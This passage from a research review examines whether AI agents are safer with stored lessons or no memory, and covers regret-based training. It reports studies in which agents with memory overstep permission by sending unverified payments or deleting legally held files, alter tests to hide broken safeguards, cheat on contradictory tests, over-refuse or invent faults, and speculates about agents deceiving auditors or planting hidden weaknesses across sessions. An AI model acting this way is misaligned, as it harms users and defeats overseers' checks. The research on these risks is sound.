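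The lessons didn't stop similar failures, but that doesn't show they were useless. The researchers counted two failures as related if a program rated the descriptions of their errors and causes as similar enough, and errors in financial formulas probably have similar descriptions even when the mistakes differ. There was also no matching run without lessons, so nobody knows how many failures the lessons prevented. Accuracy on new problems did rise from 70% to 78% when the reflector was given earlier failures like the current one. Diagnoses seem to improve when the model can identify a mistake as part of a pattern.

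Lee and colleagues compared lessons from failures and successes, using science experiments and Minecraft crafting tasks. Agents did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. But agents given only lessons from failures failed most often at tasks they could usually do without memory.

One likely reason is that a failed run doesn't show which of its many actions caused the failure. In a crafting example, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that worked. An agent that was given only the lessons followed that one and failed. Regret can cause the same over-correction in people, who may avoid a good option after one bad result.

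The same study collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model judged that 52% of these failures happened because the agent followed something in its memory. In 70 of those cases the lesson was wrong, and in the rest it was valid but didn't fit the task, the agent misused it, or the memory held a better one.

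The proposed remedy, *WikiTrace*, links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the complete record. The agent sees all the lessons at the start and is instructed to check a lesson's source if the lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another or comes from a failed run. In the crafting example, the agent opened the record of a successful run, saw that the procedure worked and corrected the lesson before acting.

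Over eight tests, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 80.3 with ExpeL, 81.7 with ReasoningBank, 87.0 with WikiTrace's lessons alone and 90.2 with the links as well. On tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, the failure rate was 9.7% when it ran again without memory, 6.5% with WikiTrace's lessons alone and 4.5% with the links as well. A good set of lessons can therefore make an agent more reliable even at work it can already do, though ExpeL and ReasoningBank didn't achieve this.

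Wang and colleagues, by contrast, got the best results from successful runs when they limited their system to one kind of guidance throughout. Plans from those runs worked best for household tasks and actions from them worked best for shopping, while warnings from failed runs were best for neither. The system did better still when it could choose the kind of guidance for each task. Failures therefore don't seem to be a better source of guidance in general, though an agent that learns only from successes misses some useful guidance.

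### Testing a lesson before storing it

Instead of leaving the agent to check a lesson during the task, a system can test it first. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat each lesson as a hypothesis with four parts: when it applies, what the agent should do, what effect this should have and how to verify the result. The system adds the lesson to the agent's memory temporarily and compares the agent's performance with and without it on three sets of tasks:

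- 8 tasks where the lesson should help, on which the average score must rise by at least 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1,
- 16 tasks designed to expose a lesson that is too broad, of which the agent may fail at most 5%,
- 16 tasks that the agent already solves, on which the average loss must not exceed 0.01.

One failure out of 16 is 6.25%, so a single failure in the second set blocks the lesson. If the lesson is useful but too broad, the system narrows the conditions for using it and tests it once more.

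The lesson "never delete a volume" would probably pass a test in which every volume holds live data, but it would fail if the test also included disposable volumes that the user wanted to delete. A narrower lesson, such as "before deleting a volume, look up which environments use it," could pass both tests.

In one run, the system kept 104 of 380 candidate lessons. It rejected another 101 that had helped enough on the first set of tasks but did too much damage elsewhere. Those 101 failed about 23% of the tests that check whether a lesson is too broad, compared with 1.3% for the lessons it kept. A system that checked only whether a lesson helped with similar tasks would have stored all 101. When the researchers removed the breadth tests, the share of stored lessons that turned out to be harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%.

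These comparisons are more informative than the overall scores, which are surprisingly high. GPT-4o-mini completed 82.7% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks with this method, while the larger GPT-4o completed 48.8% with a standard agent and no lessons.

The tests also require many runs and a lot of setup. Running 40 tasks with and without a lesson takes up to 80 runs, and the system can propose three lessons per episode. Each task needs an automatic check of the result, and for a lesson about deleting data, somebody has to build copies of the data that the agent can safely delete.

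Asking a language model to judge a lesson takes fewer resources than testing it but is less reliable. When Tang and colleagues replaced their tests with a model's judgment, the average AppWorld score fell from 78.8% to 74.1%. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 screen new rules, a rule-based agent's success in the online shop rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to their own design, which otherwise kept only records, lowered its success from 56% to 44%.

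### Regret over what to write down

A true lesson can also leave out a detail that the agent needs in a later episode. Shen and Li measure a similar loss within a single episode in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations* (2026). Their agent plays text-based cooking games and can't keep its full history. After every step, a writer model rewrites a short note, and a reader model chooses the next action using only that note and its current observation.

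Let p be the probability that the reader assigns to the right action. *Write-time regret* is then

ln p(with the best note) − ln p(with the note actually written)

The best note has the same maximum length but is written in hindsight. To approximate it, the researchers show the writer the full history, have it write eight notes, and keep the one that makes the right action most likely. The *budget loss*, ln p(with the full history) − ln p(with the best note), measures what any note of that length has to leave out.

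If the reader gives the right action a probability of 0.9 with the full history, 0.8 with the best note and 0.3 with the actual note, the budget loss is 0.12 and the write-time regret is 0.98. Nearly all of the loss comes from writing down the wrong things. Unlike cumulative regret, which uses one fixed choice for the whole sequence as its comparison, write-time regret compares each note with the best note for that decision.

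The results from the games were similar. With the full history, the reader won about 98% of them. It won at least as many with a note of about 47 tokens that listed the true facts it needed. With notes of up to 128 tokens written by a language model, it never won more than 17%. Regret also grew with delay, rising for ordinary summaries from 0.79 when the agent needed the recipe soon after reading it to 1.66 when there were 40 extra steps in between. Roughly speaking, the probability of the right action was 45% of what the best note would have given after the short delay, and 19% after the long one.

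Shen and Li then trained the writer to prefer notes that helped the reader later. This raised the share of games won from 3.3% to 10.4% at the shortest delay but made no clear difference at longer ones. A fact in the notes helps only if every later rewrite keeps it, and the writer usually dropped it before then. A hand-written instruction to always record certain kinds of fact, such as where the food and tools were, worked better. With notes of up to 256 tokens, this instruction led to wins in 30% of games at the shortest delay and 15.6% at the longest.

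Lessons that last across episodes have an advantage over these notes, because a system can leave them unchanged and store the full record beside them. But the model writing a lesson still can't predict which details will matter in a later episode. A fixed list of what to include could help too. For a deletion, the list might include the check that would have revealed the danger and the number of similar deletions that had gone well.

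## Is an agent safer with stored lessons or with no memory?

Stored lessons often help agents complete more tasks, but that doesn't necessarily make them safer. In most direct comparisons so far, agents with memory did more harm than the same agents without it, even when everything in the memory came from harmless work. However, the agents in these experiments mostly stored successes and users' preferences, so the effect of storing an agent's own serious mistakes is largely untested.

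### The case for forgetting

If developers test a memoryless agent on a thousand tasks and then release it, the model and instructions in the ten-thousandth episode are still the ones they tested. The behavior of an agent with a memory also depends on what has happened to it since testing. DeChant points out that nobody can know in advance what that memory will contain, because that depends on what people and other agents do. It is also hard to predict how the agent will use it. In one of DeChant's examples, a household robot sees its owner borrow sugar from the neighbor. Later, when somebody asks it to bake cookies, it tries to do the same without realizing that it needs permission to enter the neighbor's apartment.

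Memory could also change how an agent applies its values. Seth Herd, in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, imagines an agent that values being helpful and harmless to people. If it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and stores that belief, the same values will lead to very different behavior. Herd thinks it would be hard to block such beliefs without also blocking useful learning. In 2025, Herd could cite only thin evidence, such as reports of ChatGPT claiming to be self-aware, which some people attributed to its memory feature. Forgetting wouldn't fully prevent this drift, since a long conversation can apparently also shift a model's stated values.

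An agent that forgets will also find it harder to carry out a plan over several episodes. DeChant argues that an agent can't keep up a complicated deception unless it remembers both what it did and what it told people. With a memory, it could also learn when safety audits take place and behave well only then. DeChant cites an experiment in which researchers pressured GPT-4 to do something illegal in a simulation. The model used strategic deception about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. But a scratchpad isn't a memory that lasts between episodes, so this supports the argument only indirectly.

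Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a broader case for limited systems. He objects to researchers' usual picture of advanced AI as a single rational agent, which began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. In his EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he describes today's AI systems as performing services, which means doing something somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources." GreaterWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* contrasts such a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. Drexler's argument is about limiting tasks, and a service with memory could still be limited in this way. But forgetting helps enforce the limit, because an agent can't resume yesterday's project unless something in its context prompts it to.

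An agent without memory can still pursue a goal across sessions. It can leave a comment in a code file for a later session to find. Its sessions can also work toward the same goal without communicating, because they all follow the same policy. For example, every session might add the same hidden weakness whenever it edits a certain kind of file.

### The case against forgetting

An agent that never changes will repeat its mistakes and keep falling for the same tricks. Suppose a misleading message has a 2% chance of getting a memoryless agent to reveal a password. An attacker who sends it in 100 separate sessions has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, because the agent is no more likely to resist the hundredth attempt than the first. If the attacker finds wording that always works, it will keep working until somebody changes the agent or the systems around it.

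A memoryless agent also loses its discoveries. Herd points out that users don't want to pay for an agent to work out something important again every time, or risk that it won't succeed. Such discoveries can matter for safety too. One session might discover that a company's test and live databases share a volume, but the next session won't know that unless it checks.

DeChant argues that memory could also help people supervise agents. Nobody can watch everything an agent does, and people can't explain why it acted as it did without an accurate history of its actions. But these benefits only require a record, which the agent doesn't have to read. A company can keep full logs of a memoryless agent and search them after an accident. DeChant thinks memories could be easier to use than simple logs, but a log the agent never sees can't change its behavior or help it plan a deception. DeChant also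 observes that an agent's history is unusually easy to keep from it, because that history isn't on the internet.

One of DeChant's suggestions resembles regret. Users could warn an agent by giving it records of bad episodes it never went through, so that it recognizes when it is starting to do something similar. The agent could then learn from another agent's mistakes. But this works only if the agent can tell which later situations are similar, and experiments suggest that agents often can't.

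### Harmless experience and harmful requests

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with and without memories of harmless work. In one setup, the agents drew reusable procedures from 812 ordinary web tasks or 269 household tasks, and their memory then stayed fixed. The researchers gave them harmful requests and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of these requests that the agents carried out.

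The rate rose for every model on all three sets of requests, a total of 21 comparisons. On BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, it rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Chance is unlikely to explain all 21 increases, though it could explain a single increase of six tasks out of 100.

A longer context can make a model less reliable regardless of its content. To allow for this, the researchers ran a second setup, in which the memory grew as the agents worked, then removed the memories and padded the instructions to the same length. The table gives attack success rates for the five models in this comparison.

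| Model | Browser, no memory | Browser, memory | Browser, padded instructions | Household, no memory | Household, memory | Household, padded instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
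| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

The padding had little effect, so the cause must be what the memories contain. Zhao and colleagues had people read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the memories described how to get things done but not when to stop. In one case, somebody asked the agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. Its memory included advice to activate important items such as lighting, and to break tasks into steps. The agent planned to do both, in that order.

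In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory mainly corrected the format of the agent's output. Without the memory, the agent had failed to carry out the harmful request because it got the format wrong. So some of the apparent safety of a memoryless agent comes from formatting errors, and that protection disappears once the model improves.

### Stored refusals

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues gave agents memories of 50 harmful requests mixed with memories of ordinary work. One group had memories of refusing the harmful requests, another had memories of carrying them out, and a third had both. This is the closest test so far of a regret-like memory, because the stored refusals are examples of holding back.

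Memories of carrying out harmful requests made agents more likely to do so again. Memories of refusals largely prevented this increase, even alongside memories of compliance, but they also made agents complete fewer harmless tasks, a sign of over-refusal. The pattern was similar across four models. In the household tests, agents with both kinds of memory were in between, safer than those with only memories of compliance and more useful than those with only memories of refusals. Zhao and colleagues plot these results without stating the figures, so it is hard to say how much less useful work the safer agents did.

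A stored refusal isn't quite regret, though, because the agent had made the right choice. In the other kind of memory, the agent had made the wrong choice, but the memory recorded it as a success. No group had memories that paired a harmful action with a note explaining why the agent should have refused. Such a note might lead to less over-refusal, because it could specify what made the request harmful, but this experiment didn't test that.

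### When shortcuts earn good ratings

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger effect in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and wrote down strategies. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before this process to 54.4% with the strategies in its context. The attack success rate rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because in about a quarter of cases the agent neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

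Memories can also mislead an agent about what its users need. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which an agent's history showed that an action had usually earned good feedback, then gave the agent a request where that action was wrong. In one, a medical assistant that had done well by reassuring people told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated the old action even though it was now harmful in more than 60% of cases, and never chose it without the memories. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

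A single incident can make an agent with memory less safe. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent behaved consistently until about the 60th, when its safety collapsed. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each stage, but their logs support this explanation. The agent learned the opposite of what regret would have taught it, because its only feedback on the mistake came from the customer who benefited.

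Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of feedback in *MemEvoBench*. They gave agents memories that mixed sound and misleading advice, and had a simulated user complain about safe answers that had some drawback and praise risky shortcuts. In tasks that required tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behavior rose from 73.5% to 94.0% over three rounds with this feedback, and from 75.9% to 84.3% without it. An agent that learns what to regret from its users' reactions may come to regret being cautious.

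Both groups also tried remedies. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Xie and colleagues gave agents a tool for correcting their memories. With Qwen3-235B, this cut unsafe answers to questions from 76.9% to 16.7% in the third round, but in tasks that required using tools, it only cut unsafe behavior from 83.1% to 70.0%. The correction tool lets agents edit their own memories, which DeChant opposes, so it would be safer for the agent to propose corrections and somebody else to approve them.

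### Does the risk grow as memories build up?

Counting an agent's errors over time can't show whether it is safer with or without memory, because its work may also get harder. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an assistant processed a mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering a period when the company was approaching collapse. Violations accumulated both with and without memory as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

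They therefore kept the test questions the same and varied only the memory. An office assistant first processed a certain number of messages and then answered 40 fixed questions, without storing its answers. For each question x and number of earlier messages ℓ, let U(x, ℓ) be 1 if three conditions hold, and 0 otherwise:

- the answer with memory is unsafe,
- the answer without memory is safe,
- the unsafe content comes from the memory.

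The memory-induced violation rate, which is the average of U over the questions, usually rose as the memory grew. In simulated medical and university offices, it reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for one that mainly used recent messages. Shuffling the earlier messages didn't remove the trend, so the main cause seems to be the amount of stored material.

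These rates are high partly because the researchers picked questions that had caused trouble in a pilot test. With randomly chosen questions, the rates were lower but still rose. The measure also leaves out cases where memory turned an unsafe answer into a safe one. But in a separate comparison, agents with memory had more violations overall.

Summaries added to the risk by combining facts that should have stayed separate. In one example, an assistant processed two emails offering severance pay, £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The summary in its memory recorded these amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

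The researchers also tested agents that can run commands and keep their memory in plain files. Each agent had a workflow note that could lead it to expose passwords, and the researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless notes around it. The agents exposed passwords more often in all seven combinations of model and platform, although with only 20 test workflows, a rate of 10% means two cases. None of the agents flagged the problem. A lesson about a past mistake could lose its influence in the same way if it sits among months of routine notes.

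### The memory trap

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) explains how harmless memories can lead to harm. Suppose a user tells an agent to delete a scratch file without asking first. That permission makes sense for scratch files, but the agent might later apply it elsewhere in two ways.

In *write-time overgeneralization*, the agent writes a note that is broader than what the user meant. If the note says "don't ask for confirmation," an agent that follows it exactly will still act too freely. In *read-time overgeneralization*, the note may be accurate, but the agent applies it too broadly. For example, it reads that the user didn't want to confirm the deletion of a scratch file, and decides not to ask before deleting a database.

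Liang and colleagues define these errors with three sets of situations:

- sc(H), where the lesson of the original session H really applies,
- sc(m), the situations that the memory m says it covers,
- sc_π(m), the situations in which the agent π acts on the memory.

Write-time overgeneralization means that the memory's scope, sc(m), includes situations outside the scope of the session history it came from, sc(H). Read-time overgeneralization means that the agent acts on the memory in a situation outside both scopes. A complete transcript of the session doesn't broaden the scope, so any misuse of it must happen at read time.

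A stored lesson can do a lot of damage if it loses one condition. Suppose acting without asking is right for scratch files and harmful everywhere else, and one in five later tasks involves something else. An agent that follows a lesson limited to scratch files does no harm. If the lesson omits that limit, the agent does harm in 20% of its later tasks.

To test this, the researchers had agents do minor chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent first asked for confirmation, the user told it not to bother, and the agent could then write a note for later sessions. In a new session, it faced a task with much higher stakes that required asking the user or running a check first. With notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in 35% to 81% of episodes, compared with less than 1% without memory. The table gives the rates for 100 coding tasks in which the agent should have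 asked the user.

| Model | No memory | Full transcript | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6% | 33.2% | 81.3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.4% | 11.4% | 49.4% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 38.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Fable 5 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5.0% |

Rates were similar for everyday tasks such as payments and appointments, although the agents had formed their notes only during coding chores. In one example, Sonnet 4.6 had noted that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." It then sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials. Without the note, it raised the problem every time.

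The notes also made agents skip checks that wouldn't have bothered the user. Opus 4.7 wrote a note after deleting a scheduled job. In a later session, a user asked it to apply rules that would delete old files. An optional check would have shown that a legal order required some of them to be kept. The agent skipped the check and deleted eleven years of correspondence in all ten runs with the note, and in none without it. This resembles the PocketOS deletion, except that here a memory led the agent to skip the check.

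In most cases, notes did more harm than transcripts. The difference was very large in another experiment, where agents first repaired outdated software tests, so changing the test was correct. The researchers then gave the agents correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a permission check that gave unknown users an administrator's rights. In 82.3% of cases, Sonnet 5 with notes from ten earlier repairs changed the test in a way that hid the fault. The rate was 0.8% with transcripts of the same repairs and 3.2% without memory. The transcripts included the evidence that the earlier tests were outdated, while the notes often kept only the instruction to update a test that conflicts with the program.

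Better models may not solve the problem. Fable 5, the strongest model in the study, was the least affected by permission notes and seldom hid a broken safeguard. But on a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the specification, notes raised Opus 4.8's rate of cheating from 29% to 74%, and raised the older Sonnet 4.6's rate by only 4 percentage points.

### From recklessness to false alarms

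In the same study, memory also made agents too strict. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam or a report that somebody had approved without checking. They blamed it on feedback that had let errors through, and were angry that they had been reassured instead of corrected. The agents wrote notes about this and later reviewed other work.

The models' notes made them find faults that weren't there. Without memory, the models claimed to find a flaw in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With the notes, the rate rose from about 1% to 60% for Opus 4.7, and reached 65% for Sonnet 5 and 54% for Fable 5. With its note not to "round up, hand-wave, or skip justification," Opus 4.7 accused a sound business argument of attacking a straw man, although it had praised the same passage without the note. All five models also gave lower grades to correct mathematical proofs when they had notes.

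A stricter reviewer may also catch more real errors, so these figures show only the downside. Still, this is the best available evidence of how a memory of harm can affect an agent. As regret would, the memory links a bad outcome to a lack of care and prompts more care, but the agent then takes extra care where it isn't needed. The harm came from other people's feedback, though, and the agent learned of it secondhand, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent would respond to a record of its own mistake.

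Memories of kindness had the opposite effect on agents. After users had asked for comfort and no criticism, Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of the errors in their math, up from 22%. So memory can make an agent too lenient or too harsh, depending on what the earlier user wanted.

### Keeping a lesson within its limits

These experiments give good reason to be cautious about memory, but they don't fairly test whether regret would help. Liang and colleagues chose later tasks that lay outside what the notes should cover, and they say their results don't show how often the problem occurs in real use. Their agents also had little room to improve. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in less than 1% of the high-stakes tasks. To find out whether lessons from mistakes help, researchers would need tasks in which the memoryless agent often does harm, along with similar tasks in which the same action is safe.

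The evidence suggests that an already careful agent is safer with no memory, or at least none that relaxes its checks. An agent that keeps making the same harmful mistake has more to gain from a stored lesson, as long as the lesson states when it applies. Liang and colleagues suggest recording the task, the occasion and who gave permission. A note about a mistake could likewise record the warning sign that was present, so that the agent can tell in a later session when it is safe to go ahead.

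Careful wording isn't enough, however. Notes that a model judged to be fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones, so people or programs that read only the notes would miss much of the danger. GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but its notes still affected its behavior in most tests. Developers therefore also need to test behavior, as Tang and colleagues did before storing a lesson.

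They can also limit what a memory is allowed to change. Liang and colleagues propose that the program running the agent ask the user before a remembered preference leads to an irreversible action. A simple version would let memories add checks but never remove them. The note about scratch files could then no longer lead the agent to skip the check on a payment, while a lesson from a deleted database could still make it check before deleting anything. Over time, though, the checks would accumulate, and the agent might become too slow or timid to be useful. Somebody would have to review them regularly and remove the ones that never find a problem, though a useful check against a rare disaster would also find nothing almost every time.

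## Can training carry the correction that the agent forgets?

A memoryless agent can still change its behavior if its developer updates its weights. Reinforcement learning does this in a way that resembles regret. A bad result makes the action that led to it less likely in later episodes, even though the model remembers none of the episodes it learned from.

### What a training update does

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, called *policy gradient*, the model acts, a program scores the result, and the program then changes each weight θ by

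Δθ = η × A × ∂ ln π(a)/∂θ

Here π(a) is the probability the policy gave to action a, and η is a small number that sets the step size. A is the *advantage*, the reward that followed the action minus the reward expected on average. The last factor measures how much a change in θ would raise the action's probability. The update therefore makes the action more likely next time if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

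Suppose the agent is at the risky company again, where 5% of volumes hold live data, a check costs 1 and deleting live data unchecked costs 100. It skips the check 80% of the time, and one weight controls this through the formula π(skip) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Its average reward is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × (−1) = −4.2. With η at 0.01, a single episode has these effects:

| What happened | Reward | Advantage | Regret | New chance of skipping |
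|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped, live data | −100 | −95.8 | 99 | 76.8% |
| Skipped, test data | 0 | +4.2 | 0 | 80.1% |
| Checked, live data | −1 | +3.2 | 0 | 79.6% |
| Checked, test data | −1 | +3.2 | 1 | 79.6% |

A disaster moves the weight in the opposite direction from a harmless skip, and about 23 times as far. Harmless skips are only 19 times as common as disasters, so over many episodes the agent learns to check.

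The last row shows how the training update differs from regret. Checking a volume that turns out to hold test data wastes a minute, so it has a regret of 1. The update still makes checking more likely, because losing 1 is better than this agent's average. Advantage usually compares a result with an average, whereas regret compares it with the best act the agent passed up. The training program, not the agent, makes the comparison, and later episodes contain no explanation of why the model now checks more often.

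Training also corrects only the mistakes that occur during training. If the training tasks included no live volumes, skipping the check would bring no penalty, and training with the same formula would lead the agent to stop checking.

### Disasters that drop out of training

A model can forget to avoid a disaster even after experiencing it in training. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues studied this problem in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first posted in 2016). They used deep Q-networks, which estimate the total reward that will follow each action and learn from a store of past experience. Once an agent has learned to avoid a disaster, safe episodes replace the records of it in the store. The network's estimates for dangerous situations then drift, and the agent returns to those situations. A very large penalty doesn't prevent this, because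 the record of the penalty is lost along with the record of the disaster.

In their simplest example, a player on a hill earns more the higher she stands but falls off if she goes too far. A good policy is to go left above some height and right below it. The network soon learned to avoid falling, but after further training it always went right.

The remedy, *intrinsic fear*, adds a second network:

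1. After each catastrophe, the program puts the last k situations before it into a danger buffer, and the earlier ones from that episode into a safe buffer.
2. The second network trains on equal numbers from both buffers. It learns to estimate F(s), the probability that situation s will lead to a catastrophe within k steps.
3. The program subtracts this fear from the value that the first network learns to predict.

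In symbols, the new target is

y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action there. The *fear factor* λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the hill it was 40, while a step could earn at most 1, so even a 10% predicted chance of falling cost as much as four of the best steps. The program never deletes anything from the danger buffer, which is practical because catastrophes are rare.

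With the fear model, every agent on the hill stopped falling within 14 runs. Replaying catastrophes more often, without a fear model, didn't help. In a pole-balancing task, some agents failed when the fear model flagged danger only in the last five moves, because by then it was too late to recover. They did better when it flagged danger 20 moves ahead. Agents with the fear model scored higher in all three Atari games, but in *Seaquest* they lost lives about as often as before.

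Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much this caution can reduce reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger, then an accurate fear model lowers the average reward by at most λε. With ε at 1%, that is 0.005 when λ is 0.5, but 0.4 when λ is 40, which could be much of the agent's average reward. The guarantee is therefore useful only if good work rarely goes near danger. An agent that has to delete volumes every day is regularly near danger, and a strong fear could make it refuse deletions it should carry out.

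Fear in this sense predicts a catastrophe but doesn't indicate a better action, so it isn't quite regret. It still suits a memoryless agent, because the danger buffer is part of the training program and the finished agent can run without it.

Ten years later, researchers have only partly solved the problem. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues tested simulated robots whose bodies or tasks keep changing. One has to run below a speed limit while it loses and regains its legs, and another has to move objects without tipping over a mug of coffee. A good agent should stay within its safety limits and remember how to handle earlier conditions when they return. Existing methods generally could not do both.

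An earlier paper, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods for Control* (2025), found that a method built for safety forgot more than elastic weight consolidation, which is built to limit forgetting and penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. Combining the two approaches reduced forgetting, but Coursey and colleagues describe such combinations as a partial remedy. Both papers also allow occasional violations, which is too lenient for irreversible errors. A developer who trains a model to check volumes and later trains it on new coding tasks therefore has to test whether it still checks them.

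### Training on low-regret decisions

Training can also use regret as the score. The regret-loss that Park and colleagues tested on small models is hard to apply to a language model that writes out its reasoning and decisions word by word. *Post-Training LLMs as Better Decision-Making Agents* (Park, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method. The model plays the same decision problem several times, a program calculates the regret of each run, and the model trains on the lowest-regret runs, including the reasoning it wrote in them, before the cycle repeats.

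In one problem, a software company chooses each round between a subscription, a one-time price and a free basic version. The trainers generate the rewards, so they can calculate what every choice would have earned. The model doesn't need this information after training.

The table gives regret before and after training on problems where the model saw every option's reward after each round. Gemma-2-9b played 50 rounds and GPT-4o mini played 25, both more than in training.

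| Model and pattern of rewards | Average regret, before | After | Worst regret, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b, bell-shaped | 20.6 | 20.5 | 137.2 | 93.1 |
| Gemma-2-9b, uniform | 28.5 | 12.1 | 227.5 | 122.5 |
| Gemma-2-9b, wave-like | 18.0 | 13.3 | 186.8 | 139.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, bell-shaped | 27.4 | 25.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, uniform | 22.3 | 17.1 | 70.8 | 39.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, wave-like | 11.2 | 9.8 | 40.6 | 39.6 |

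The evidence is weaker for problems in which the model sees only the result of its own choice, as an agent at work usually does. GPT-4o mini's worst regret over 100 rounds fell from 173 to 144 after training. But the difference between its regrets before and after training wasn't clear statistically (p = 0.089), and it was less clear still for Gemma and another small model (p = 0.28 for both). These models are also small and old by late-2026 standards.

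The trained model starts a new episode with a better way of learning from results, but without a correction to any particular mistake. A memoryless agent can use that skill, but it has to start learning again in every session.

Choosing the runs with the lowest regret can backfire when disasters are rare. Suppose a trainer at the risky company scores single deletions by what each volume turned out to hold. For 95% of the volumes, the best runs are those that skipped the check. A model that imitates the best runs but can't tell the volumes apart will skip the check 95% of the time. Its average loss will be 4.8, compared with 1 if it always checked. Scoring each choice by its average reward avoids this, and the researchers define regret that way for the problems with partial feedback.

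Training can also use regret to score single steps. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) describes a first attempt in which the language model receives a reward for each move instead of one for winning or losing the hand. The rewards come from a program that has already learned the game through counterfactual regret minimization and compares the actions available at each decision. This is closer to regret than an ordinary advantage is, and it shows which move was at fault, but it requires a program that can already evaluate the alternatives.

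### Regret in people's preferences

Often no program can score an agent's work, so developers use people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare two pieces of behavior, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Most methods assume that people prefer whichever piece has earned more reward so far. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead proposes that they prefer the one with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best possible behavior. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) gives the probability that a person prefers piece 1 to piece 2 as

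P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(regret₂ − regret₁)))

Two hypothetical recordings show an agent that is about to delete a volume. In the first, it spends a minute looking up what the volume holds. In the second, it spends a minute reading an irrelevant log. Both have a reward of −1 so far and nothing has gone wrong, so a method that counts only past reward treats them as equal. But the second agent still has to make the check, so its regret is 1 and the first agent's is 0. The formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first recording. Training on such preferences could therefore teach an agent to check before deleting, without the agent having to lose a database first.

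In the 2022 study, this model predicted real people's preferences better than the usual one did. People can also learn to apply it deliberately. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) taught volunteers to work out the "biggest possible final score" after each path and corrected their practice answers before collecting their preferences.

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) showed how to train a policy directly on regret-based preferences, without reinforcement learning. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, developed a version for language models called RePO. They define the regret of a step as the value of behaving optimally from that point minus the value of taking the step and continuing as the model actually did. This compares the step with the best alternative rather than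 with an average.

They compared RePO with DPO, a widely used method based on reward, and with KTO, which draws on psychological research about how people weigh gains and losses. The first two tests in the table measure how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers. MATH is a set of math problems. All scores are percentages.

| Test and model | DPO | KTO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|
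| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-1.7B | 23.9 | 34.7 | 36.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Qwen3-4B | 32.9 | 52.3 | 55.1 |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen3-1.7B | 23.4 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen3-4B | 44.5 | 63.9 | 60.1 |
| MATH, Qwen3-1.7B | 53.4 | 54.4 | 54.5 |
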